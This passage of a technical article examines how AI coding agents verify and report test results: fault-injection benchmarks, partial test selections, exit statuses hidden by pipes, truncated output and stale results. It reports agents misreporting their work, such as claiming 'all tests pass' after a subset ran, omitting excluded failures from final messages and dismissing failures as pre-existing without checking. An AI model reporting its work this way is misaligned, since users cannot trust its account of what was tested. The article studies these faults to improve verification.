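| Lasting barrier to the repair | Read-only file system; no disk space; unreadable source code; write-protected source code; missing dependency; sandbox lost early | Try the permitted remedies, then say what outside help it needs |
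| Limit on testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python environment; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the useful edits and say what remains unverified |
| Temporary fault | One failed Git call; two failed sandbox calls | Try again and continue |
| Mismatched task | The reported bug is already absent | Check the behaviour and report the mismatch |

The researchers tested eight models: Kimi K2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger and a smaller Qwen3-Coder, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Terra and Sol versions of GPT-5.6. Each run was limited to 80 steps and each shell command to three minutes. The researchers ran the combinations of model, task and fault twice, once with an extra tool for requesting human help and once without it. With the fault-free runs, this gave 19,371 traces, which the study calls trajectories.

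Agents could always report that their work was untested. An agent finished by calling `task_complete`, which has a true-or-false field named `verified` and a field for explaining why verification is incomplete. The extra tool, `escalate_to_human`, ended the run with a ticket that described the fault, the evidence, the fixes the agent had tried and the help it needed.

For the faults that limit testing, the researchers counted an ending as appropriate if the agent set `verified=false` or, where it had the extra tool, escalated. The shares of appropriate endings were:

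| Fault | Without the escalation tool | With the escalation tool | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox lost after an edit | 78.8% | 97.9% | +19.1 (16.9 to 21.4) |
| Tests unreadable | 12.1% | 14.8% | +2.7 (0.1 to 5.4) |
| Python environment damaged | 37.3% | 37.1% | −0.2 (−3.6 to 3.1) |

Losing the sandbox after an edit is closest to an interrupted test run. In the billing project, after the agent changed `pricing.py`, every call, including `pytest`, returned a connection error. Most agents ended these runs appropriately without the tool, and nearly all did with it. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, since the tool adds a second ending that counts as appropriate.

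The low shares for unreadable tests and a damaged environment do not show that most agents made false claims, because the rule counts every `verified=true` against the agent, whatever it ran. When only the test files are unreadable, the shell still works, so the agent can write and run its own tests. Once the sandbox is gone, the agent can't run anything, which may be why agents admitted much more often that their work was unverified. Some runs also ended without a claim. Without the tool, Haiku and Kimi hit the step limit or stopped calling tools in more than a third of their runs under these three faults.

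The researchers looked more closely at substitute checks in nine GPT-5.6 Terra runs with another fault, a missing dependency. These runs had ended inappropriately with the escalation tool, although their counterparts without it had ended well. In these runs the agent had tested the code in isolation or with a stand-in for the dependency, and eight of the nine final reports disclosed the problem. The researchers did not judge whether the checks were good enough. Substitute tests fall short of full verification because the required check never ran. But "I wrote 12 tests of my own, and they pass" can still be accurate, and a true-or-false field cannot record that.

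To find out how many claims were false, the researchers would have had to compare each one with its trace. They counted a claim as supported only if a run relevant to the task had succeeded on the delivered version of the code. Of 5,674 endings with `verified=true`, 37 were supported, 17 were contradicted and 5,620 were unresolved. The share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.30% (17 of 5,674), if all the unresolved claims were sound, to 99.35% (5,637 of 5,674), if they were all false. The audit provides almost no information about how often these agents made false claims. The 17 contradictions among the 54 resolved claims can't serve as an estimate either, because there is no evidence that those 54 were typical.

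A later experiment with the smaller Qwen3-Coder model resolved a larger share of its claims. OpenAI's Codex reviewed 74 of 240 positive flags and found 56 supported, two contradicted and 16 ambiguous. This suggests that positive flags often reflect a relevant test run. But the 74 were a selected subset, and no person independently checked the labels.

The escalation tool had the largest effect when a lasting fault blocked the repair. Without the tool, agents had seen enough after about 7.5 steps to know that they needed outside help, but they made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs reached the step limit and so ended without a final report. With the tool, that average fell to 17.5 calls, and the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%.

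An escalation doesn't guarantee that the user learns what the agent tested. A judge model rated nearly all of 3,149 tickets as fully describing the fault and the help needed. But it rated 35.7% as giving only a partial account of the agent's progress, a category that includes what the agent had verified.

Some models rarely used the tool. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model submitted a ticket in only 19.7% of its runs with lasting faults, so the researchers added a monitor to its harness that reminds the agent of the errors it has encountered and supplies a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks, the monitor raised the escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then repaired the environment after each escalation, and the share of solved tasks rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. By the time the agent first ended its work, 13 of 510 runs without the reminders contained an unsupported verification claim,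 compared with 5 of 510 with them. When work after the repair is included, the counts were 22 without the reminders and 32 with them. This difference could be due to chance, and the researchers do not claim an overall improvement.

### When to try again

An agent that stops at the first error will give up even when the fault is temporary. In one of ImpasseBench's temporary faults, the sandbox rejects two calls and then works normally. Ten of the 816 runs with the escalation tool ended in a request for help at this point, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. All ten submitted an empty patch, which failed the hidden tests.

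In each of the ten runs, the agent first hit the error while editing a file. Terra escalated in nine of the 15 runs where an edit failed first and in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. The difference may have other causes, because the agent's earlier actions determined which tool failed first. In 14 other runs across both models, the agent also hit the error while editing but continued. All 14 runs produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the hidden tests.

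The researchers also added automatic retries to the harness for the smaller Qwen3-Coder model. After a connection error, the harness retried up to twice, waiting one second and then two. It repeated only a short list of harmless queries. If an edit had failed, it ran a simple command such as `pwd` to check whether the sandbox responded, because repeating the edit might have applied it twice. All 102 runs with the temporary sandbox fault recovered with automatic retries, but all 102 also recovered without them. All retries failed in the 101 runs where they began after a permanent loss. Because the first two errors look the same whether the fault is temporary or permanent, ImpasseBench requires three failed calls in a row before it treats the sandbox as lost.

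Rerunning a test suite doesn't help if the suite takes longer than its time limit. If the agent can't raise the limit or run the suite in the background, it can run the test files in several groups that each finish within the limit, without editing anything between runs.

A killed run can also cause failures in the next one. pytest fixtures set up what a test needs and usually remove it afterwards, but `TERM` ends the process before they can clean up. The pytest-sigil plugin makes pytest treat `TERM` like Ctrl+C. Its page, *Proper fixture resource cleanup by handling signals*, lists what a killed run may leave behind: open database connections, temporary files, running containers and file locks. According to GNU, the time limit doesn't apply to a command's child processes with `timeout --foreground`, so a server started by a test may keep running and occupy its port. If the billing suite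 shows new failures right after a killed run, the agent should look for such leftovers before it changes any code.

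## Partial test selections

A test run can finish without failures and still cover only a small part of the required check. Suppose the agent in the billing project has just made the edit that breaks three tests in `test_statements.py`:

| Step | What the agent does | Text that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits `pricing.py` | Confirmation of the edit |
| 2 | Runs `pytest -k pricing` | "collected 240 items / 222 deselected / 18 selected", "18 passed, 222 deselected in 26.90s", exit status 0 |
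| 3 | Reports: "Prices now round to the nearest cent, and all tests pass." | Nothing; the turn ends |

The `-k` option makes pytest run only the tests whose names match an expression. Here it selects the 12 tests in `test_pricing.py`, because pytest also matches file names, and six tests elsewhere with "pricing" in their own names. The run finishes well within the two-minute limit. The tool result is complete and accurate, and it includes the number of tests left out. But the agent's report is wrong to say "all tests pass", because only the 18 selected tests ran.

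### Ways to narrow a run

Few developers run a six-minute suite after every small edit. They run the tests closest to their work and leave the rest for later, and test runners make this easy. pytest can select tests by file, directory or keyword. It can also select by marker, a label such as `slow` that developers attach to tests. In the billing project, the common options would work like this:

| Command | Tests that run | Trace of the others in the output |
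|---|---|---|
| `pytest test_pricing.py` | The 12 in that file | None |
| `pytest -k pricing` | The 18 that match "pricing" | "222 deselected" |
| `pytest -m "not slow"` | All without the marker `slow` | The number deselected |
| `pytest --lf` | Those that failed last time | A notice that pytest reran earlier failures |
| `pytest -x` | All of them, up to the first failure | A notice that pytest stopped, if a test failed |

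Selecting tests by file leaves the least evidence that other tests were left out. pytest's *Working with custom markers* shows a run with a marker filter that ends in "3 passed, 1 deselected", so a reader can see that one test did not run. When given a file name, pytest never collects the other files, so only the command shows that the run was restricted. The output, for example "collected 12 items" and "12 passed", is the same as for a complete run in a project with 12 tests.

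A passing `pytest --lf` run does not show that the full suite passes. Suppose an agent runs the full suite, gets 237 passes and three failures, corrects `statements.py`, and then runs `pytest --lf`, which reruns only the three failed tests. Even if all three now pass, the agent would be wrong to add them to the earlier 237 and report 240 passes. Those 237 tests ran before the correction, which could have broken one of them, such as a test of yearly summaries that also uses `statements.py`. The agent needs to run the full suite again.

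Options that stop a test run at the first failure don't skip any tests if nothing fails. Examples include Jest's `--bail` and Go's `-failfast`, which starts no new tests after the first failure, according to Debian's copy of the manual.

Jest's `--onlyChanged` option runs only tests related to changed files, according to Tessl's *cli usage*, a summary of Jest's options. The option covers only uncommitted changes, so if an agent commits its edit and then runs `jest --onlyChanged`, Jest may run no tests, in which case it still exits with 0.

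Even a command without a filter may run only part of the test suite. Tests can skip themselves when something they need is missing, such as a database, and pytest returns 0 even if every test skips. Agents often work in a sandbox without a network or a database, so their full run may cover less than the same command on the project's own servers. If `test_statements.py` contained 30 tests that all needed a database, the broken version would produce "210 passed, 30 skipped". The project's configuration can also add a filter to every run, though in that case the maintainers chose the scope, not the agent.

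### Filters that match nothing

An agent can mistype a filter or use the old name of a test that somebody has renamed, and then no test runs. Test runners disagree on whether that is a success. For a suite of 240 tests, they print roughly the following:

| Command | If 18 tests match | If no test matches | Exit status if none match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pytest -k` | "18 passed, 222 deselected" | "240 deselected" | 5 |
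| `go test -run` | "ok" and no count | "ok" and "[no tests to run]" | 0 |
| `cargo test` with a name | "ok. 18 passed", "222 filtered out" | "ok. 0 passed", "240 filtered out" | 0 |
| `jest -t` | "222 skipped, 18 passed, 240 total" | "240 skipped, 240 total" | 0 |
| `jest` with a file pattern | "18 passed, 18 total" | "No tests found, exiting with code 1" | 1 |

pytest is the safest of these, because it reserves an exit status for runs without tests. Jest distinguishes between a pattern for files and a pattern for test names. If no file matches, it fails, unless the command includes `--passWithNoTests`. If files match but no test name does, Jest counts all the tests as skipped and succeeds.

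Go gives the least information. Without the verbose flag `-v`, a package that ran 18 tests and one that ran 240 both produce a line beginning with "ok". A run that selects no tests also passes. This is intentional, since one of Go's own tests checks for "ok" followed by "[no tests to run]". A user who proposed making such runs fail argues that the warning is easy to miss and can disappear when an editor or another program runs the tests, and that somebody who sets a filter probably wanted to run at least one test.

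In some cases Go omits even the warning. A Go test can contain subtests, which a user selects by adding a slash and the subtest's name to the filter. A 2021 Go issue reported that Go printed a plain "ok" for some filters whose subtest part matched nothing. One participant defended this, arguing that the enclosing test does start, so "no tests to run" would be wrong. That may be right, but the subtest the agent wanted to check still has not run.

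Cargo, the build tool for Rust, prints a separate summary for each group of tests. The last one often covers only the examples in the documentation and may show "0 passed" even after a successful run, so an agent has to read all the summaries. With any of these runners, an agent should never report that "the tests pass" based on a count of zero passes.

### How likely 18 passing tests are to miss three failures

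If an agent picked its tests at random, the chance of missing every failure would follow from simple counting. Let N be the number of tests in the suite, f the number that would fail and n the number the agent runs. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n tests from N, and C(N − f, n) of them contain no failing test. The chance of a clean pass on broken code is therefore

C(N − f, n) / C(N, n).

For the billing project, N is 240, f is 3 and n is 18. The fraction simplifies to (222/240) × (221/239) × (220/238), or about 79%. The factors are the chances that each failing test in turn lands among the 222 tests that don't run. For the 80 tests that finish before a two-minute limit, the same calculation gives 29%. The result depends heavily on how many tests the edit has broken:

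| Tests run | 1 of 240 fails | 3 of 240 fail | 10 of 240 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 18 | 93% | 79% | 45% |
| 80 | 67% | 29% | 2% |

To reduce the chance of missing all three failures to 5%, the agent would have to run 151 randomly chosen tests, well over half the suite. A small random sample is likely to miss an edit that breaks only a few tests, though it can catch one that breaks many.

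The formula also shows how much a clean pass should change a reader's estimate that the edit is broken. Suppose the reader starts with a 20% chance the edit broke three tests and an 80% chance it broke none. If 18 randomly chosen tests pass, the chance that it broke any falls only to about 17%, and if 80 pass, it falls to about 7%.

Real selections aren't random, which can make them better or worse at catching failures. An agent that searches for callers of the rounding function will find `statements.py` and may run `test_statements.py`, which exposes all three failures. That selection is far better than a random one of the same size. The filter `-k pricing` picks tests by the name of the module the agent edited, so it always misses the failures, which are in another file. The first 80 tests of an interrupted run always miss them too.

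Failures also tend to cluster. If the 240 tests were spread over 20 files of 12, and all three failures were in one file, a randomly chosen file would miss them 95% of the time. Twelve tests drawn at random from the whole suite would miss them 86% of the time. Agents usually select tests by file, and usually choose files close to the edit. These selections are good at finding mistakes in the new behaviour but worse at finding damage in distant parts of the program.

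### When a subset is enough

Software engineers have studied for decades which existing tests to rerun after a change, a problem they call regression test selection. Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold, who worked out much of the theory in the 1990s, call a selection method safe if it never leaves out a test that would expose a fault in the changed program. A tool that uses a safe method typically records which parts of the old version each test executes, compares the old code with the new, and selects every test that executed a changed part.

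The argument for leaving out the others is that a test that executes no changed code will do exactly what it did before, so its old result still holds. For this to work, several things must be true:

- The old version passed the tests, and their results were correct.
- Someone has identified any tests whose expected results are now out of date, for example because the user wanted different behaviour.
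- Nothing that influences the tests has changed except the code, which rules out new library versions, different data and tests that depend on chance or on the clock.
- The record of what each test executes is complete and belongs to the version before the edit.

Suppose all 240 tests in the billing project passed before the edit, and 60 of them execute the rounding function, including the three that now fail. Those 60 take about a minute and a half, so they fit within the default time limit and would expose the fault. If all 60 passed after a correction, the agent would have good reason to believe that the whole suite passes. But it would still be inferring the results of the other 180 tests, which haven't run on the delivered version. Running the 60 counts as full verification only if the project accepts such a selection as its required check.

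Test selection tools differ in how finely they track dependencies. *TDAD* (2026) reviews approaches that track whole files, classes or single methods. Coarse tracking selects more tests than necessary, while fine tracking saves more time but needs a more detailed record. Any gap in that record can cause the tool to skip a test that would have failed.

It is hard to record everything a Python test depends on. A program can work out the name of a module at run time and then load it, and a test may depend on a template or a table of prices that no record of executed code contains. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that the available Python techniques remain unsafe. *PerfAgent* (2026), by contrast, describes pytest-testmon as missing no regressions. This plugin uses records of executed code to find the tests affected by a change, so the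 description holds only under the assumptions above. If someone changed a tax rate in a data file, for example, the record could easily fail to link the change to the tests that depend on it.

The plugin is still useful. In *PerfAgent*, an agent makes code in large projects faster, and a controlling program runs the affected tests after each round and returns any failures to the agent. This selection cut the number of tests by 66% to 99% on one benchmark and by 47% to 98% on another, compared with the full suites. The final patches were also correct more often than when the agent decided what to test. Part of the gain in correctness may come from running tests after every round and returning the failures, rather than from the choice of tests.

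### How agents choose their tests

Most agents have no tool that selects the relevant tests for them. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) points out that SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, lets the model decide which tests to run and when. If the model overlooks the relevant tests, its patch can break existing behaviour without anyone noticing. The study added a tool that runs a small set of relevant existing tests on request. In one session, the agent produced its first patch at step 25, and at step 26 the tool showed that `test_load_empty_dir` now failed.

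Other systems choose which tests to run in a separate step. Agentless, which repairs bugs in a fixed sequence of steps, records which tests pass before the repair and asks a language model which of them relate to the edited code. It then rejects any patch that makes one of those tests fail. According to the survey, the system can accept a harmful patch if the model leaves out a relevant test, or reject a good one if the model includes an irrelevant test.

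Some systems choose relevant tests far more often than others. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) measured how often three older repair systems ran the existing tests that were relevant to the bug. AutoCodeRover did so in 100% of cases, Agentless in 45% and MASAI in only 4%, although MASAI ran existing tests of some kind in more than 85% of tasks. The systems solved more tasks when they ran at least one relevant test than when they ran only irrelevant ones. Running relevant tests may not be the reason, because bugs whose relevant tests are easy to find may also be easier to fix.

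*TDAD* tries to help agents choose which tests to run. It analyses the project and writes a text file that links code to the tests a change might break. After an edit, the agent searches this file, runs the tests it finds and fixes anything it broke before committing. With the file, agents broke 155 tests, down from 562. The file is small enough to search even when the full suite is too slow to run, but it lists only the links that the analysis found, so passing those tests doesn't show that the full suite would pass.

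### Diagnosis, disclosure and overclaiming

Running a subset of the tests is often the right choice. An agent that repairs monthly statements should run `test_statements.py` after each attempt, because it needs the results of only three tests and the full suite takes six minutes. As long as the agent runs the full suite at the end, the smaller runs are a harmless part of the diagnosis and don't need to be reported.

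An agent may also end its work with only a subset, perhaps because the suite takes hours or needs a service it can't reach. An honest report could then read:

> Prices now round to the nearest cent. I ran `pytest -k pricing`, and the 18 tests it selected pass. The other 222, including the tests for monthly statements, have not run since the edit.

A one-sentence report of the command and the test counts lets the user decide whether to run the remaining tests. Reporting "all tests pass" after the same tool calls takes away that choice. "The relevant tests pass" is less clearly wrong, but it hides the agent's judgement about which tests were relevant, and that judgement was mistaken here.

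An agent's final message can also omit the test scope it gave in an earlier progress message. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, describe a session in which GPT-5.6 changed cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Partway through, the agent wrote that all 41 application tests passed and that 152 tests passed in the broader suite, excluding two failures it called unrelated and pre-existing. In its final message, it wrote only "Implementation and validation are complete."

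The change to cleo broke two hidden tests of behaviour added for an earlier request. A wider run would not have revealed this, because those tests weren't in the agent's copy of the project. A user who read only the closing message would not have learned about the two excluded failures or how much the agent had tested.

### What a passing selection predicts

Three studies from 2026 compare what agents tested with how their code performed on hidden tests. None isolates the effect of a narrow selection, because the agents chose their own tests and the hidden tests usually check behaviour that no test available to the agent covers. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to run every test that had been available to the agent on the delivered code and count the failures outside the agent's selection.

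Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, come closest to measuring the choice of tests. They looked at 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on real programming issues and classified the first test run that passed after the agent had changed the code:

| What the first passing run covered | Share of runs | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The module or file that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
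| Other tests in the repository | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of the agent's own | 5% | 60% |
| Unclassified, mostly from the SymPy project | 22% | 70% |

The success rate was 12 points higher when the agent tested the right file. The agent may have found the right file more often on easier issues, so the choice of file need not explain the whole difference. Even when the agent tested the right file, 28% of the patches failed. A patch could still fail because the researchers added the hidden tests to the file only at scoring, so the agent had run the older tests there.

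Yang and colleagues also tried a rule that ended a run only after tests with names related to the edited files had passed. This rule applied in fewer runs, saved less money, and did not raise the share of solved issues. Matching names is a crude way to judge relevance, as the 18 pricing tests show.

Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of Python projects. Each request built on the code left by the previous one. The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for their own request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run, so a passing run barely predicted whether a submission would pass the hidden tests. According to Cuadron and Gupta, the agents tested what they had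 written instead of what the request asked for.

Damage to older behaviour was much more common by the end of a chain. Depending on the model, the code passed the tests for the last request in 84% to 94% of the chains that reached the end, but in 29% to 55% of those chains, a test from an earlier request or from the original project was failing. Most of the broken tests were hidden from the agent, which weakens this as evidence against testing only the latest change. Of 1,251 submissions that broke older tests, 1,111 broke hidden tests from earlier requests, and 126 broke only tests from the original project. Running all the tests in the agent's copy could have exposed those 126 and any of the others that also broke a visible test.

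An analysis of 600 submissions from five models found no benefit from running the project's test suite. Agents had run it before 85% of the faulty submissions and 80% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the analysis also counted a run of a single test file as a suite run, provided the agent had not written that file during the same request, so it can't separate full runs from partial ones. In at least 43 of the 300 faulty submissions, the agent had selected a test that exposed the fault but submitted anyway. Its own output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure.

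In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages whose last test run failed. Results were worst when the previous stage had failed undetected, and only 24.5% of the stages that followed such a failure and ended with a passing run were correct. The agents' tests rarely covered earlier stages, so they were unlikely to find old faults.

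The breadth of the tests seemed to matter. When the agent's checks exercised every requirement in the specification, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when the checks exercised only some. The gap was about the same size when Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage of the same task. However, more capable agents may test more thoroughly, and many stages failed despite broad checks. In each of 60 such failures, the first expectation that the code violated was stated in or implied by the specifications or the original code. The agents had tested the requirement but misunderstood it or missed a case, and more tests of the same kind would not have corrected this.

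An agent can also narrow the result after the run by dismissing failures. In *FEATUREARC*, 367 stages ended with a failing test run. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but it had run the same test on the starting code in only 23. That check usually takes little work. In the billing project, the agent could put the unedited version in a separate directory and run `pytest test_statements.py` there. The three tests would pass, showing that the agent's edit had broken them.

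## Lost exit statuses, cut output and outdated results

An agent can run all 240 of the billing project's tests to the end and still report the wrong result. The command around `pytest` can replace its exit status, a filter or the harness can cut the lines that name the failures, and the code can change after the run. In each case, the trace contains a complete run of the required check.

### How a longer command hides a failure

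Agents often pipe the output of `pytest` to another command, usually to shorten it. A pipe, written `|`, passes one command's output to the next, so `pytest | tail -n 5` prints only the last five lines. GNU's *Pipelines* explains that a pipeline returns the exit status of its last command by default. Here the last command is `tail`, so the pipeline returns a success status even when tests fail.

A semicolon also hides the failure. In `pytest; git status --short`, the shell runs the second command even if the first fails, and returns the second command's exit status. The operator `||` runs the second command only if the first fails. Since `true` does nothing except return 0, `pytest || true` returns 0 whether the tests pass or fail.

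With the edit that breaks three tests, the variants compare as follows:

| How the agent runs the tests | Text that comes back | Exit status |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest` alone | All of the output, ending in "3 failed, 237 passed in 361.20s" | 1 |
| Piped into `tail -n 5` | A heading, the three failed tests and "3 failed, 237 passed in 361.20s" | 0 |
| Followed by `; git status --short` | All of the output, then "M pricing.py" | 0 |
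| With `true` as the fallback | All of the output, ending in "3 failed, 237 passed in 361.20s" | 0 |
| Output sent to `/dev/null`, followed by `; echo "Tests finished"` | "Tests finished" | 0 |
| `set -o pipefail`, then piped into `tail -n 5` | A heading, the three failed tests and "3 failed, 237 passed in 361.20s" | 1 |

Only the command that discards the output leaves no sign of the failure. With the others, an agent that reads "3 failed" in the output can tell that tests failed, even if the status is 0. A script that checks only the status will miss the failure, and a command chained with `&&` will still run. For example, `pytest | tail -n 5 && git commit -am "Fix rounding"` commits the broken version because `&&` runs the next command whenever the status is 0.

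The last row shows the usual remedy, `pipefail`. With it on, a pipeline returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, or 0 if none did. Weeks dates the option to 1998 in *Add set -o pipefail*, a request that the Austin Group accepted for the POSIX standard. The option is still off by default in Bash, and it doesn't prevent a semicolon or `|| true` from hiding a failure. In Claude Code, an agent has to set it in the same call as the pipeline, because each command runs in its own process. Anthropic also says Claude Code applies shell options from the user's startup file to each command, so a user may be able to turn `pipefail` on permanently there.

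An agent can also print the status. If tests fail, `pytest; echo $?` prints pytest's status, 1, on the last line, although the whole command returns 0. With a pipe, `pytest | tail -n 5; echo $?` prints the status of `tail`, 0, instead of pytest's. Bash stores pytest's status in `${PIPESTATUS[0]}`.

Piping test output into `grep` can reverse the meaning of the exit status. `grep` prints only the lines that match a pattern, and returns 0 if it finds a match and 1 if it doesn't. `pytest | grep FAILED` therefore returns 0 when tests have failed and 1 when they have all passed.

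Even a saved exit status is useless if nothing checks it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test that stored a program's exit code but never used it. The test checked only that every item the program printed belonged to an expected set. When the program crashed, it printed nothing, and the test passed because an empty set is a subset of any set.

### A test command that ran no tests

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents lose an exit status this way in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs in pyflow, a Python code analyser. The project's instruction file, which Claude Code loads into every session, recommended the command `pytest tests/ifds`. The maintainers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026, so the command ended in an error without running any tests.

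In 64 of 80 runs with the old instruction, at least one call ran no tests. Claude Code flagged none of those calls as an error, because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. This never happened in the 40 runs where the researchers corrected the instruction.

The models recovered in most of these runs because the output text revealed the problem. In all of Sonnet's runs, the output still showed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. Haiku discarded the error message with `2>/dev/null` in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old folder. The two models fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, and in 76 of the 78 that used the old folder, a later call ran real tests. Recovering took Sonnet about two extra tool calls per run.

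Mehtiyev and colleagues chose this project because its instruction was out of date, so their figures don't show how often agents lose an exit status in ordinary work. The habit of piping test output probably does carry over, since every run that used the old command did it. Most users would not have heard about the problem, because Sonnet mentioned the missing folder in only 17 of its 40 final reports and Haiku in 3 of 38.

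### Which lines survive a cut

pytest prints the lines that a reader needs at the two ends of its output. "collected 240 items" is near the top, and the list of failed tests and the summary line are at the bottom. Progress marks and detailed error messages fill the middle. Common filters keep different parts:

- `tail -n 5` keeps the three failed tests and the counts, which add up to 240.
- `tail -n 1` keeps the counts but loses the names of the failed tests.
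- `head -n 5` keeps the number of collected tests and loses the result. It also closes the pipe once it has its five lines, which can end pytest in the middle of the run.
- `grep passed` keeps the summary line, failures included, because pytest puts both counts on one line.
- `grep PASSED`, after `pytest -v`, prints 237 lines that each report a passing test and nothing about the other three.

The last filter is the most dangerous, since everything the agent sees is true and nothing in it suggests a failure.

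Harnesses make cuts of their own. In Claude Code, the kind of cut depends on whether the command counts as a failure, so hiding the exit status also changes what the model gets to read. By default, a verbose run with three failures would come back roughly like this:

| Length of the output | Exit status 1 | Exit status hidden, so 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 characters | Everything | Everything |
| 24,000 characters | About 10,000 characters, taken from the start and the end | Everything |
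| 40,000 characters | About 10,000 characters, taken from the start and the end | A short preview from the start, and the path of a file with the rest |

When the output is 40,000 characters long and the exit status is hidden, the model sees neither a failure flag nor the summary line unless it opens the file. The excerpt of a failed run may also miss the summary if the log is longer than 30,000 characters, because Claude Code takes the excerpt from the text it first reads back, which is limited to that length by default. Anthropic recommends raising `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH`, which sets this limit, for commands with long logs, such as a full test suite.

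Keeping the start and end of the output works for pytest, but other test runners put important lines in the middle. Go reports one package at a time, so a cut can remove the name of the failing package and leave only a final "FAIL". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that cuts far more, shortening error results to 200 characters. That is enough for the test counts, but hardly enough for three test names and their error messages.

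Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured the effects of such cuts on an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux kernel records instead of running tests. The agent's harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length. In the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%, solely because of their positions in the text. In a controlled comparison, the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. The agent still found the culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cut, because it could work out the answer in other ways. On a larger record with no obvious other way to find the answer, it succeeded in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without it. That is too few runs to settle the question, but the pattern fits pytest output. An agent can rerun failed tests if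 it loses their error messages, but without the summary it may not know that anything failed.

Sehgal and colleagues also read the code of seven agent frameworks. One of them, smolagents, deletes the middle of any output above 20,000 characters.

Cutting a tool's output does less harm if the model can see that it happened. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, searched 600 sessions of two research agents for the markers that the agents' harnesses insert where they cut output. Only 0.9% of tool results had a marker, but 367 of the 600 sessions contained at least one. The agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of cases when the marker came with advice, such as searching for specific lines, and in 44.0% when it didn't. There were only 50 markers without advice, and the harnesses didn't assign the advice at random, so the advice may not explain the whole difference.

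Nobody seems to have measured how often cut test output leads to a false report. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared two output limits, but the result was inconclusive. The experiment's records kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so the researchers could not tell whether the lower limit had ever cut anything.

Until there is better evidence, the safest rule is to treat output without a final summary as no verdict. *EnvPilot* (2026), a system that sets up software environments, is stricter and grades a log that ends without a final tally as a failure. An agent can avoid most of these problems by sending the full output to a file and then reading its last lines:

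`pytest > test.log 2>&1; code=$?; tail -n 5 test.log; exit $code`

This prints the same five lines as the pipe into `tail`, returns 1 for the broken edit, and keeps the error messages in `test.log`.

### Changes after the last passing run

An agent may read "240 passed" correctly and then change the code. The result may then no longer apply to the code the user receives, as with an edit during a background run.

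A passing test result can become outdated when an agent cleans up its changes before submitting. In a case from *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), the tests passed in a workspace with two modified files, one of them a generated parser table. The agent then restored the old parser table with Git and submitted the patch without rerunning the tests. Removing generated files from a patch is often good practice, but the tests had passed with the new table, and the submitted patch failed without it.

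Preparing for another test can also undo a working result. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, describe a task in which Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a Git repository that deploys a website. The model passed without an added instruction to verify its work. With the instruction, it deleted the repository to make room for another test, which also deleted the deployment script, and it failed even after rebuilding. This was an unlucky case, since the same kind of instruction raised average scores on that benchmark by one to three points.

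Zhang and colleagues also counted how often agents check an edit before making the next one or ending the run. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agents did so after 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns that contained edits. A low rate can be reasonable, because an agent can make several edits and test them together. A test result becomes outdated only when the agent makes edits after the last test run, and these percentages don't show how often that happened.

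*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) comes closer to testing the delivered version. Its researchers took 2,945 patches that had solved their tasks, extracted a test command from each agent's session and ran it twice on the final patch. For 450 patches, or 15%, the command no longer existed or did not pass both times with the same number of tests. Later edits could explain this, but so could unstable tests, a deleted test script or a command that had never passed.

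The remedy is to rerun the required check after the last change of any kind, including clean-up. Instructions for Codex in *Beneath the Surface* (2026) cover part of this. They tell the agent to rerun any check that failed after its last meaningful edit, and to make a final check from a fresh shell or process. A check that passed before the last edit also needs to be rerun.

### Cached results and installed copies

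Sometimes the agent runs the tests after its last edit and still gets an old result. Build tools such as Bazel, and Go's test command, save passing results and reuse them when nothing relevant has changed. Go prints "(cached)" in place of the running time, and Bazel adds the same word to the test's line of output.

A cached pass, like safe test selection, is only as reliable as the tool's record of what the test depends on. If the billing tests read tax rates from a database, the tool may repeat last week's pass after somebody changes a rate. In Go, `-count=1` forces a new run.

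Python has a different trap. Suppose the billing project keeps its code in a folder named `src`, and somebody has installed it with `pip install .`, which copies the code into Python's library folder. The agent edits `src/billing/pricing.py` and runs `pytest`, but the tests import the installed copy:

| Code that the tests import | Text that comes back | Exit status |
|---|---|---|
| The edited source | "3 failed, 237 passed in 361.20s" | 1 |
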